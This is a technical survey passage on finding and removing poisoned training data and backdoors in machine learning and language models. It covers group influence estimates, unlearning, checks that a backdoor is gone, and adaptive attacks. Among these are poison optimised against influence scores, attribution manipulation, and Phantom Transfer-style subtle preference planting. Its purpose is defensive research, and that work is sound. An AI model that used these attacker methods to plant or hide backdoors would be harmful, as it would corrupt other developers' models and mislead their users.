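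Some poisoned data teaches a behaviour whose only trigger is the task itself, such as inserting a brand name whenever someone asks for a poem. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for this kind of behaviour using only the outputs of the fine-tuned and original models. It finds the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then searches the responses for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's. The method works only if the affected task is among the 141 and the behaviour involves repeated wording. It doesn't trace the behaviour to training examples, but it gives a developer a specific task and phrase to measure.

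No audit of the finished model can catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can make a backdoored model look exactly like an honestly trained one. Checking that the trainer followed the prescribed algorithm would not help either, because the trainer can manipulate the algorithm's random choices. An attacker who only supplies data has less control, and the poisoned examples may still be in the training set.

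If a text search for the recovered trigger doesn't find the poison, the developer still needs attribution. The model audits described here all assume that the defender has no training data, so none of them tested how well a developer can use a recovered trigger or behaviour to find the poison.

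## Effects of groups of poisoned examples and what removal requires

A developer who knows the trigger can activate the backdoor and score every training example by its effect on the output. But once the model has learned the backdoor, each poisoned example is redundant because the others teach the same behaviour, so each can score near zero even though together they cause the output.

### Why one poisoned example barely matters

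Suppose that the attack success rate after training on $n$ poisoned examples is

$$s(n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(n-150)/20}}$$

The curve is invented, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also suggests that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. On the curve, the attack's success rate with 250 poisoned examples is 0.993. The derivative of $s$ there is 0.00033 per example, so adding up 250 derivatives predicts that removing all the poison would lower the success rate by 0.083, to 0.91. Removing it actually lowers the rate by 0.993, to almost zero.

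| Poisoned examples | Success rate | Derivative per example | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.0035 | 0.35 | 0.075 |
| 150 | 0.500 | 0.0125 | 1.88 | 0.499 |
| 200 | 0.924 | 0.0035 | 0.70 | 0.924 |
| 250 | 0.993 | 0.00033 | 0.083 | 0.993 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.00003 | 0.008 | 0.999 |

The predicted drop in success rate is too large when the attack half works (the prediction is 1.88, but a success rate can't fall by more than 1) and far too small when the attack works well. An attacker can therefore make each poisoned example look less important by adding more poison than necessary.

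As with the 20 examples that taught a model an insult, measuring the log-odds solves the problem. The log-odds here are $(n-150)/20$, so the predicted fall from removing all 250 examples is 12.5, which is exactly right. A developer should predict the change in log-odds first, then convert it back into a success rate.

A linear datamodeling score would probably not reveal the original error, because small random subsets contain so little poison. Removing a random half would leave about 125 poisoned examples and a success rate near 22%, which is a better test, but it would also remove half the clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) object more broadly, in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, that the score assumes effects add up, so a method may score well because it shares that assumption.

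### Redundancy inside the model

Using log-odds corrects for an output that has levelled off. But poisoned examples can also have redundant effects on the parameters, in which case a better measurement is not enough.

Take a regression model with a single weight for the trigger. Its training data contains 250 poisoned examples with the trigger, each with a target value of 1, and weight decay of strength $\lambda = 1$ pulls the weight towards zero. Training settles at a weight of 250/251, or 0.996. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula for how far a regression weight falls when a set $S$ is removed. With weight decay included, it is

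$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i r_i}{\lambda + \sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the feature (here 1 if the trigger is present) and $r_i$ is the example's remaining error. Each poisoned example has an error of only 1/251, because the model fits them all well. Removing one lowers the weight by 0.000016, and 250 times that is 0.004. Removing all of them lowers it by 0.996, because the denominator shrinks from 251 to 1. Nothing else in the data holds the weight in place.

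The influence function keeps the denominator at 251 whatever the defender removes, so it also predicts a fall of about 0.004. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear regression, the effect of removing all copies of an example can exceed the sum of the effects of removing each copy alone by an arbitrarily large factor.

Estimating the effects of ordinary groups is less of a problem. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that predicted and actual group effects correlated surprisingly well across many kinds of groups, even when the predictions were far off in size. They also showed theoretically that this correlation need not hold in general. Basu and colleagues later found that group estimates were fairly accurate for small neural networks but poor for large ones.

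### Second-order corrections

A second-order correction accounts for the curvature that a linear estimate ignores. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) applied one to the change in the parameters and got better estimates for linear models. For the 250 duplicates above, however, a second-order correction would raise the predicted fall only from 0.004 to 0.008.

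Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, instead apply the correction to the measurement. Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i)$ be the parameter change associated with example $i$, $u_S$ the sum of these over the group, and $H_\phi$ the matrix of second derivatives of the measurement. The predicted effect of removing the group is

$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla\phi^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^\top H_\phi\, u_S$$

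The first term is the usual sum. The second contains a contribution from every pair of examples in the group. A pair's contribution is large when both examples move the parameters in directions that affect the measurement in the same way.

Heo and colleagues tested this by removing groups of similar examples and retraining, using six combinations of dataset and model, the largest model being a small image network. Their estimates had the highest rank correlation with the true effects in all six, up to 0.67 higher than the ordinary sum. The 2019 correction was unstable. Removing similar examples is a more relevant test for poisoning than removing random subsets, although the test included no backdoors.

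In the success-rate example, the same kind of correction raises the predicted fall for 250 poisoned examples from 0.083 to 0.60, which is much closer to 0.993. For 300 examples, the corrected prediction is only 0.07. A local correction therefore helps near the bend in the curve but fails once the backdoor is well established.

A group's total effect can also be near zero because large effects cancel. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) divide a group into clusters, estimate each cluster's contribution, and adjust its weight. They found that simply summing the members' scores tended to be less accurate when those scores varied more. Looking at clusters could help a defender whose suspect group contains both poison and clean examples that oppose it. But they drew their groups at random and checked the estimates against the proximal Bregman response function, so they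 did not test whether the method predicts the result of retraining after coordinated poison is removed.

Clean examples can also strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small poisoned set could fail to teach a backdoor by itself but teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model learns from the clean examples that the bad behaviour goes with the trigger, not with the task in general. An accurate attribution method might therefore give some clean examples high scores. A defender who judges each poisoned example alone would underestimate the mixture's effect.

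### Searching for the group

Testing every possible group is impractical. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that, at a microsecond per set, checking every set of 10 examples out of 100 would take about 200 days, and checking every set of 11 would take four and a half years. For a single regression coefficient, they found a faster way to identify the most influential set of $k$ examples. The method starts with a guess $\eta$ for the largest possible effect, gives each example the score $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$, and selects the $k$ examples with the highest scores. The actual effect of removing them becomes the new $\eta$, and the process repeats until the set stops changing. The method relies on the ratio formula above, which neural networks don't follow.

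For other models, the usual approach is to remove the highest-scoring example, refit the model, and score the rest again. Hu and colleagues compared this with scoring all the examples just once. Rescoring found sets with greater influence in all their experiments, which included linear regression, classification and a small neural network for handwritten digits. It works because removing one example can reveal the influence of another.

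Removing the highest-scoring example first can still be a mistake. Konrad and Kuschnig describe a five-point dataset in which the point with the largest individual effect isn't in the most influential set of three, so a method that starts by removing that point cannot find that set. Redundant poisoned examples cause the same problem, because the example with the highest individual score may well be clean. Removing clusters of similar examples together, as the Poison Forensics method does, should help.

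### When the defender finds only part of the poison

In the invented success-rate curve, the attack succeeds less than 5% of the time only if at most 91 poisoned examples remain. To reach that level, a defender facing 250 poisoned examples has to find 159 of them, or 64%. With 500, the defender has to find 409, or 82%, and with 1,000, the share rises to 91%. Recall that is high enough against one attack can therefore be too low against a larger one.

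Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, found a similar threshold in a real experiment. They put a small white patch on 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, relabeled them all as one class, and assumed that the developer had identified only some of them. Retraining from scratch without the identified images did not improve results on patched images until the developer had identified at least 80% of the poisoned images. Trends were similar when they poisoned 0.2% of the data instead of 1%.

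Researchers who study unlearning for privacy usually treat retraining without the deleted data as the ideal result, but in that setting the developer knows exactly which data to remove. Here, the developer has found only some of the poison, and the rest is enough to teach the model the backdoor again during retraining.

The threshold depends on the kind of attack. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs, every additional mislabelled image they removed helped. The threshold may also depend on which examples the defender finds. Goel and colleagues used a random sample of the poison, whereas a detector finds the examples with the highest scores. Li and colleagues removed several attacks by retraining without the examples that Δ-Influence had traced, though in one case it had identified only a fifth of the poison.

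### Changing the model without retraining

In Goel and colleagues' tests, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed the patch backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned examples identified. SSD compares each parameter's importance for the identified examples with its importance for the rest of the data, then shrinks the parameters that are much more important for the identified examples. A small sample is enough because all the poisoned examples rely on the same parameters.

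The method lowered accuracy on clean images by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. A follow-up, *Potion* (2024), reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.7% with SSD to 1.4%. SSD also failed to correct the model's confusion of cats and dogs, apparently because that error was spread over many parameters. *MUBox* (2025) found that even when the developer knows all the poisoned examples, the success of unlearning methods varies greatly with the type of attack and its setting.

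Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, combine detection and unlearning for models that summarise text. The poison in their experiments has no trigger. It consists of summaries that reverse the document's sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or introduce a demographic bias, and the trained model does the same to ordinary documents. The defence has three stages:

1. Estimate each training example's influence on 1,000 clean validation documents with DataInf, a fast approximation of the influence function. Keep the 20% of examples with the largest influence in either direction.
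2. Check these candidates with separate tools for sentiment, toxicity, factual consistency and bias, and flag any that fail.
3. Take up to 50 small gradient steps that raise the loss on the flagged examples. Stop if the quality of summaries on clean data falls below 95% of its original level.

With 10% of the data poisoned, this repair removed the bad behaviour in 85.3% of cases, averaged over nine models and six datasets. The measure of summary quality fell by only 0.004. The table compares the repair with other ways of repairing the model.

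| Method | Bad behaviour removed | Change in summary quality | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 100% | 0.000 | 18 minutes |
| Thota and Nilizadeh's unlearning | 85.3% | −0.004 | 14 minutes |
| Retraining only the affected parts of a divided model | 76.1% | −0.010 | 22 minutes |
| Pruning | 70.0% | −0.017 | 8 minutes |
| TracIn, then unlearning | 68.0% | −0.012 | 35 minutes |

Retraining looks like the better choice here, since it removed all the bad behaviour and took only four minutes longer than unlearning. Elsewhere, the paper describes the time saving from unlearning as four- to sixfold, which doesn't match these times. Unlearning saves more time for big language models, where one run took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours.

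The top 20% of examples contained between 71% and 86% of the poison, depending on the model and attack, but the paper reports recall of 84% to 94% after the second stage. The second stage only filters the first stage's candidates and can't recover poison that the first stage missed, so the reported recall probably counts only the poison among those candidates. In that case, the two stages together found roughly 60% to 80% of the poison. That would make it surprising that retraining without the detected examples removed all the bad behaviour, especially given Goel and colleagues' threshold.

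The first stage would probably not work for a backdoor, because it measures influence on ordinary documents and not on triggered inputs.

### Looking for clean examples instead

A defender can also search for examples that are almost certainly clean and discard anything doubtful, because many defences need only a small trusted set. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed in *META-SIFT* that some of these defences need the set to be very pure. One detector caught 99.95% of the poison with a trusted set of 100 clean images, but only 3.1% when one of the 100 was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors left an attack success rate of 13% with a clean trusted set and 82% when eight of its 1,000 images were poisoned. Keenan and colleagues' detector was less fragile, losing little accuracy with 5% contamination.

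Checking by hand is unreliable. Zeng and colleagues asked 48 professional data labellers to find the poison in sets of 1,000 small photographs, 10% of them poisoned. The labellers missed about 10% of the poisoned images when the attack changed the label, but more than 86% when it changed only the image. Self-influence, an example's estimated effect on its own loss, was also a poor guide. For two of four attacks, choosing the images with the least suspicious self-influence scores gave a set with a higher proportion of poison than choosing at random.

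Meta-Sift starts from the idea that a model trained only on clean data should have a high loss on poison. It looks for the division of the dataset that makes this loss as large as possible. Since there are far too many divisions to try, the program gives every example a weight between 0 and 1:

- The model trains on the examples in proportion to their weights.
- A small second network sets the weights from each example's loss. The program adjusts this network to increase the model's loss on the examples with low weights.

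The program repeats this with several random seeds, combines the weights, and keeps the highest-weighted examples in each class. In tests with four datasets and twelve attack settings, the chosen examples were all clean under a wide range of attacks.

A thousand clean photographs can't replace a training set of 50,000, so the defender still needs another method to find the poison or repair the model. Meta-Sift also relies on poison being hard to predict from clean data. That condition is doubtful for subtly flawed code, which a model trained on normal code may predict quite well.

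### Removing poison in rounds

A developer who can retrain several times doesn't have to find all the poison at once. They can score the examples, remove the highest-scoring ones, retrain, and score again, as when tracing a single bad output. Because the poison is redundant, each round should also remove examples that closely resemble the highest-scoring ones. Retraining can start from scratch or from a checkpoint saved before the model saw any of the suspect data.

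In the invented example, removing 80 of the 250 poisoned examples lowers the success rate only from 99% to 73%. But it also makes the derivative for each remaining poisoned example about 30 times as large, so if the developer uses the success rate as the measurement, the next round should find them much more easily.

The last poisoned examples are harder to find because, with 70 left, the attack succeeds only 1.8% of the time and the derivatives are small again. Leaving those 70 in the dataset is still risky, because if the next batch of training data contains another 100 poisoned examples, the success rate returns to 73%. Once the developer has found a feature the poisoned examples share, such as the trigger, searching the whole dataset for it is a better way to find the rest than more rounds of scoring.

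Retraining matters because continuing to train on clean data may not remove a backdoor the model has already learned. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) continued training backdoored models on thousands of entirely clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on one set of tasks and at 100% on another.

### Checking that the backdoor is gone

The developer should test the repaired model on triggered inputs that played no part in the scoring. A clean result on a few inputs is weak evidence. If the backdoor never fires in 300 independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). With only 30 trials, it could be almost 10%.

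Removal should lower the attack success rate to that of a model that never had the backdoor, which may not be zero. In *MUBox*, a model retrained without any poison still had an apparent attack success rate of about 10%, the same as a clean model. The developer should also repeat the retraining with different random seeds and compare the results with runs that remove an equal number of randomly chosen examples. Otherwise, the backdoor may seem to disappear because of ordinary variation or because the training set is smaller.

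If the developer repairs the model by further training, the comparison should include a model that gets the same amount of ordinary training. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) does this to distinguish deliberate removal from forgetting. Its control model trains on similar text without examples that teach it to ignore the trigger.

The timing of the test matters too. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attack success was low after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which the trigger would appear. The backdoor emerged during fine-tuning on clean data, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

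A repair may also suppress a backdoor without removing it, as happened with the sleeper agents trained to talk like pirates. One way to check is to train the repaired model on a few poisoned examples and see how quickly the backdoor returns. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tried this on a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. After two repairs that pruned parts of the network, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. The backdoor returned much more slowly after the paper's own method, which removes particular directions from the weights. The most useful comparison would be with a model that had never learned the backdoor, since 50 examples might be enough to teach that model the backdoor too.

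## Attackers who know how the defence works

The derivative that helps a defender find poisoned examples can also help an attacker design them. Unrolled sensitivity is the rate at which a measurement changes as an example is given more weight in training. With almost the same method, an attacker can calculate how the measurement changes with the example's content, then edit the content to move the measurement in the direction they want.

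### One derivative for both sides

Take an example with content $x_i$ that the model uses once, in plain gradient descent. Let $u$ be the vector that the backward pass has carried from the final measurement to that step. The defender's derivative and the attacker's derivative are

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_i} = -\frac{\eta}{|B|}\,u^\top \nabla\ell(x_i) \qquad\qquad \frac{d\phi}{dx_i} = -\frac{\eta}{|B|}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\Big(u^\top \nabla\ell(x_i)\Big)$$

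with $u$ held fixed on the right. The attacker's derivative is the derivative of the defender's score with respect to the example's content. An attacker who follows it therefore raises the poison's score as well as its effect, provided that both sides use the same measurement. In the one-parameter training run where the poison comes last, changing the poison's value from 5 to 6 raises the final parameter by 0.5. It also raises the poison's sensitivity by 0.5, from 2.125 to 2.625.

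The attacker chooses the measurement, which the defender may have to guess. But only the defender can usually work with the real training run. The attacker has to develop the poison on an imitation, and it may not work in the real run.

Attackers used this derivative long before anyone could compute it for a large model. Back-gradient poisoning (2017) computed it by working backward through the training of small models, and MetaPoison (2020) saved computation by looking only a few training steps ahead. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang used influence functions instead. By changing one of 1,800 training images too slightly for anyone to see, they could make a model misclassify a chosen test image, and some of these changes caused errors on several test images at once. They argue that models are vulnerable when a few examples have a lot of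 influence, which is also when a defender should find it easiest to trace an error. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes later attacks that used influence functions to speed up the search for poison. It adds that these functions capture modern deep networks poorly, which is a problem for both attackers and defenders.

REPLAY let Engstrom and colleagues compute exact derivatives through a whole training run. They used it to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, requiring only that pixel values stay valid. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. They designed the poison for a smooth version of training, but it also cut the accuracy of an ordinary version from 92.8% to 82.6%.

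This attack doesn't exploit any weakness in a detector. It lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so a developer would notice it. The attack uses the average loss on held-out images as its measurement, and any defender can compute that too. The sensitivity of that loss to each training image should identify the altered images fairly well, though Engstrom and colleagues did not test this.

Infusion, a 2026 method, uses EK-FAC influence functions to make small edits to existing training examples, so a defender who looks for suspicious new documents will find none. On CIFAR-10, editing 100 of 45,000 images was about as effective as adding a few images that openly showed the behaviour. On small language models, the edits sometimes made a target word more likely but rarely changed the output. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that Infusion changes behaviour reliably only in image models,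 and that its effects on language models shrink as training continues. Infusion worked best at strengthening patterns the model already had, so it looks like a weak way to plant a new backdoor.

*Winter Soldier* provides stronger evidence for language models. Bouaziz and colleagues taught models secret replies that appeared nowhere in the training data. They wrote the poison using one pretrained model and tested it on others, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, that they trained from scratch. When 0.003% of a 360-million-parameter model's training tokens were poison, the secret replies appeared among its 20 most likely next tokens so often that the probability of a chance result was about $10^{-14}$. This effect is large enough to prove that someone used a dataset, but an attacker who wanted the model to produce the reply would need a larger one.

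Scoring examples by their gradients might find this poison. Bouaziz and colleagues looked for text whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the secret reply. GAS, the detector based on renormalised gradients, scores examples by the cosine of the angle between gradients, which measures the same alignment. A defender who knew the secret prompt and reply could therefore expect the poison to rank very high, although nobody has reported trying this. Without the prompt and reply, the defender has nothing to compare the poison's gradients with.

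### Passing the outlier filters

Many early defences removed training examples that looked anomalous, such as those far from their class average. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five of these filters on linear classifiers. None of the published attacks they tried got past the filters, because the attacks' designers had mostly not considered defences. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang then designed attacks in which the poisoned examples had to pass the filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

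The attacks exploit some filters that are very sensitive to individual examples. A filter that removes examples with no close neighbours, for instance, will keep a tight cluster of poison because the poisoned examples are close to each other. The attacks also exploit others that are much less sensitive because they rely on summaries such as the class average, which barely changes when 3% of the data is poisoned. An attacker can predict such a filter's threshold and keep the poison within it. Filtering by training loss did not help either, because the poison could have a low loss in the poisoned model.

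The results are mixed for defences that measure effects. Three percent of the data caused most of the errors, so the poison's combined effect on the test loss was very large. But the attacks could place all the poison at as few as two distinct points, which made each poisoned example redundant. Influence functions would probably underestimate each example's effect, and a low training loss would also shrink its gradient. Removing exact duplicates would be a sensible first response to this attack.

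### Poison that blends in with clean representations

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all assume that a backdoored model represents poisoned and clean examples differently. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed this for a wide range of existing attacks, then asked whether it must be true of every attack. Earlier attackers had reduced this difference by controlling the training procedure, whereas Qi and colleagues assumed an attacker who supplies only a small part of the data.

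Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the separation. The model may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it outweighs everything else in the image, or it may learn the backdoor as a separate task that doesn't use the image's ordinary features. Their attacks discourage both by making the trigger an unreliable guide to the label during training. Some training images contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the model has to use the trigger and the ordinary features together. The triggers also vary between training images and are weaker than the one the attacker uses later. They report that the attacks evaded existing defences based on separation, kept a high success rate and barely lowered accuracy on clean images.

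The mislabelled images still have to make the model more likely to choose the attacker's class when the trigger is present, so a defender who measures effects should see this in their sensitivities. The correctly labelled images with the trigger work against the backdoor, so their sensitivities should have the opposite sign. If the defender adds up the scores of all the images with the trigger, the two kinds will partly cancel. Measuring effects on the training images would also work less well than measuring them on a real triggered input, because the training images contain a weaker trigger. No published results show how much either problem would matter in practice.

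### Manipulating the attribution scores

Some researchers want to pay people for training data according to its influence, which gives providers a reason to inflate their scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied a provider who makes small changes to real examples before handing them over. The 100 most influential training examples for each test output earned a payment. With a logistic regression classifier of handwritten digits, altering 100 of 11,000 examples raised the provider's share of the payments from 1.0% to 6.3%. Across the experiments, the attacks raised the share to between 1.9 and 6.4 times its original size. Random changes of the same size had little effect on the share in the image tests.

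One attack exploits the fact that outliers tend to be influential. It needs only the predictions of an earlier version of the model, and it also worked on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The other uses imitation models and the simple product of two gradients, yet it raised scores from influence functions, TRAK and another attribution method. Switching attribution methods may therefore offer little protection.

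These attacks make examples look more important, which is the opposite of what a poisoner wants for the poison. But a poisoner could use inflated examples as decoys that push the poison down the ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that, under fairly strong conditions, changing $k$ of $n$ training examples changes the influence scores of the others by order $k/n$. Decoys would therefore leave the poison's scores almost unchanged and work only by outranking the poison. They would also have to influence the triggered output, but the experiments measured influence on ordinary outputs. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider an attacker who causes the defence to remove too much clean data. They suggest limiting how much it can remove before a person investigates.

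In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) study an attacker who leaves the training data unchanged but trains the model, choosing parameters that produce the desired influence scores with almost the same accuracy. This works because influence functions evaluate the model only at its final parameters. On three image datasets, the attack moved a randomly chosen training example to the top of the influence ranking in 64% to 88% of attempts while losing at most three percentage points of accuracy. Giving the example more weight in training never achieved this. Yadav and colleagues also prove that some examples have scores that no choice of model can manipulate.

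The experiments used only linear models on top of fixed image features, and they raised scores instead of lowering them. Still, they are a warning to anyone who receives a finished model from a contractor and uses influence functions to audit the data. Someone who can repeat the training run is better protected, because honest training from the recorded starting point, data order and random seeds would produce parameters different from the tampered model's. An attacker who only supplies data can change the parameters only through that data.

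### The most direct test of an effect-based detector

Hammoudeh and Lowd's test of GAS is still the clearest example of poison optimised against a score meant to measure effects. The attacker, who had limited memory, barely reduced detection. The researchers chose the attack on which GAS had performed worst, which made the test harder. They did not adapt their text attack in the same way, because it could only replace whole words, which gave the attacker fewer options.

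In three of the four pairs of classes, GAS removed only 17.5% to 36% of the poison before the model classified the target image correctly. In the fourth, it removed 85%. It never removed more than 0.2% of the clean data. Leaving most of the poison in place is acceptable if the attack has a single target and no longer works on it, but the remaining poison may be enough to keep a backdoor working.

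Hammoudeh and Lowd also list situations in which their defence may fail, besides attacks with very few poisoned examples. The poison may be so common, perhaps 10% of the data, that its scores are no longer outliers. The attacker may also find poison that changes the target's label without being more influential than clean examples. They treat whether an attacker can do this as an empirical question that depends on the dataset, model, target and attack.

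### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits filters' reliance on the content of individual examples. The poison consists of short, ordinary answers written by a language model instructed to admire a certain person, religion or country. The researchers removed every answer that referred to the subject or showed detectable approval of it. Models from other developers still came to favour the subject after being fine-tuned on the remaining answers.

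The attack survived 11 defences, although one of these was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Some of the others gave the defender far more knowledge than a real one would have, such as a language model filter that was given a full description of the attack and its subject. In the main tests, no filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, which is close to the filters' rate for clean data.

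The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, fine-tuned on data cleaned in different ways, named the subject when asked for its favourite in a category. With only 50 questions per model, differences of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance.

| Defence | United Kingdom | Stalin | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 36% | 59% | 78% | 66% |
| Language model that knows the attack | 32% | 55% | 68% | 46% |
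| Paraphrasing every answer | 52% | 22% | 24% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on real poison | 36% | 0% | 56% | 34% |
| SPECTRE | 36% | 57% | 82% | 56% |
| Spectral signatures | 36% | 65% | 78% | 72% |
| Activation clustering | 30% | 49% | 64% | 56% |

The failure of the three representation-based methods is weaker evidence against them than it seems. These methods rely on training to amplify the difference between poisoned and clean examples, but Draganov and colleagues used a separate sentence encoder that had never trained on the poison. Most of the datasets were also 100% poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to differ from.

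None of the 11 defences estimated an example's influence on the model, so the experiment is not evidence that such estimates fail. It does support trying them, because how suspicious an answer looked was a poor guide to its effect. When Draganov and colleagues changed a model's internal activations to make its answers openly favour a subject, those answers planted the preference less well than the subtle ones did.

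The attack also depends on what share of the data is poisoned. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples, and both are 40% poisoned. This suggests that a few hundred poisoned examples in a large, otherwise clean dataset would achieve little. The attack is more relevant to a developer who fine-tunes on data from a single supplier or from another company's model, because that source may control the whole dataset.

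A second version of the attack planted a backdoor by poisoning half of 50,000 examples. Mentioning Ronald Reagan made the models more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion, and neither paraphrasing nor the informed filter stopped this. In simple audits of the finished models, direct questions about a model's preferences raised suspicion in every test of the version without a trigger, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. These questions worked much less well against the backdoor, although the preference was easy to measure with the right question.

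### Must effective poison leave a measurable effect?

Even poison that imitates clean data has to change the model to work, so its effect must show up in some measurement. If a backdoor makes the model give a bad reply to a triggered input, the log-odds of that reply on that input are higher than they would be without the poison. An attacker can't remove this difference without making the attack fail.

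That is true almost by definition, but it concerns only the combined effect of all the poison on one particular measurement. A detector usually also needs individual poisoned examples to have larger effects than clean ones, a measurement close enough to the attacker's, and estimates accurate enough to show the difference. Hammoudeh and Lowd infer individual effects from the combined effect by assuming that the attacker can add only a limited number of examples, such as 1% of the training set.

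A rough calculation shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose that the attack has to raise the log-odds of the bad reply by $A$, that the effects of the $n$ poisoned examples add up, and that the effects of clean examples vary around zero with a standard deviation of $s$. Each poisoned example contributes $A/n$ on average. Measured against the variation among clean examples, the effect of one poisoned example and the average effect of the whole group are

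$$\frac{A}{n s} \quad\text{standard deviations} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{A}{s\sqrt{n}} \quad\text{standard errors.}$$

With invented values of $A = 6$ and $s = 0.001$, the results are:

| Poisoned examples | Effect of each | One example, in standard deviations | Group average, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.024 | 24 | 379 |
| 2,500 | 0.0024 | 2.4 | 120 |
| 25,000 | 0.00024 | 0.24 | 38 |

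With 250 poisoned examples, each one is unmistakable. With 2,500, a threshold that catches half of them also flags about 0.8% of the clean data, if clean effects follow a normal distribution. With 25,000, catching half also flags about 40% of the clean data, so scoring individual examples is nearly useless. The average effect of the poisoned examples still stands out clearly, but to compute it the defender has to know which examples belong together.

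The obvious way to group the data is by source. A developer could add up the sensitivities of everything from one supplier, website or generating model and compare the totals. This would be much better suited to detecting Phantom Transfer than ranking 52,000 answers that all push slightly in the same direction. However, real groups also differ for reasons unrelated to poisoning, such as a shared style or topic, so their averages would vary more than the formula allows.

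*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that spread-out effects can also carry social prejudices. The researchers fine-tuned three models on stories and code that another model had written under biased instructions, after removing every example that mentioned the group the bias was about. They then asked the models ambiguous questions to which the right answer was "unknown". Training on stories raised a score for stereotyped answers, which has a maximum of 100, by an average of 25 points for Llama, 20 for Mistral and 16 for OLMo. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's effect because they use the training epoch with the largest increase for each bias. Training on code raised the score by an average of about eight points.

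Cho and colleagues attribute the effect to many weak correlations with the same bias, which add up during fine-tuning. They suggest screening data with a score based on this idea and report that it partially detects the contamination. The score relies on a prompt that represents the behaviour, so a defender would presumably have to guess which prejudice to look for.

Guessing is much harder for an arbitrary backdoor. The secret prompts in some of the *Winter Soldier* tests were 256 random tokens long, and there are about $10^{1200}$ strings of that length. A measurement that detects the poison certainly exists, but no defender will find it by trying prompts. A defender might get around this by comparing the training examples with each other. Texts optimised to match the same secret gradient should tend to match one another, so they might form a group that can be found without knowing the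 secret. However, the match between two such texts could be weak, and ordinary documents on the same topic also have similar gradients.

A defender can measure sensitivity correctly and still misjudge an example's effect on training. An attacker may add more poison than the backdoor needs, so that the derivative for each poisoned example shrinks as the backdoor becomes well established. If the defender scores the data with a smaller stand-in model, poison that affects only larger models could go undetected. Both attacks exploit the difference between the true effect and the estimate, which exact sensitivity would only partly remove.

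The argument is therefore strongest when a few examples cause a bad output that the defender has already seen. An attacker can weaken it by spreading the effect over many examples, but this requires control over much more of the data. Hiding the trigger doesn't require that extra control, and it keeps the defender from knowing what to measure, so it is probably the attacker's best option against a defender who measures effects.

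### What a fair adaptive evaluation would include

Koh and colleagues warn that defences tested only against basic attacks can create a false sense of security. They gave their attacker the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, because they held that a defence should withstand an attacker who knows more than a real one would. Draganov and colleagues applied the same reasoning to an attack, and told the defender how it worked. A success in such a test is easier to interpret because it can't be due to the other side's ignorance.

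For a detector that measures effects on training, a fair evaluation would have these features:

- The attacker optimises against the detector under test, including its threshold and any retraining that follows. The obfuscated language model in Keenan and colleagues' tests had learned to evade a different detector, so it is only indirect evidence.
- The attacker has enough computing power, and the researchers report how much. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's test, the memory limit had already weakened the attack before the attacker tried to evade anything.
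- The results include both the detector's recall and the attack success rate after retraining. Poison can evade a detector by becoming harmless, which is not a failure of the defence.
- The amount of poison varies, from a few examples with strong effects to thousands with weak ones. Some tests add decoys or correctly labelled examples with the trigger.
- The researchers decide what the defender knows before the test begins. If the defender has never seen the backdoor fire, they can't choose the measurement with the trigger in mind or set the threshold using labelled poison.
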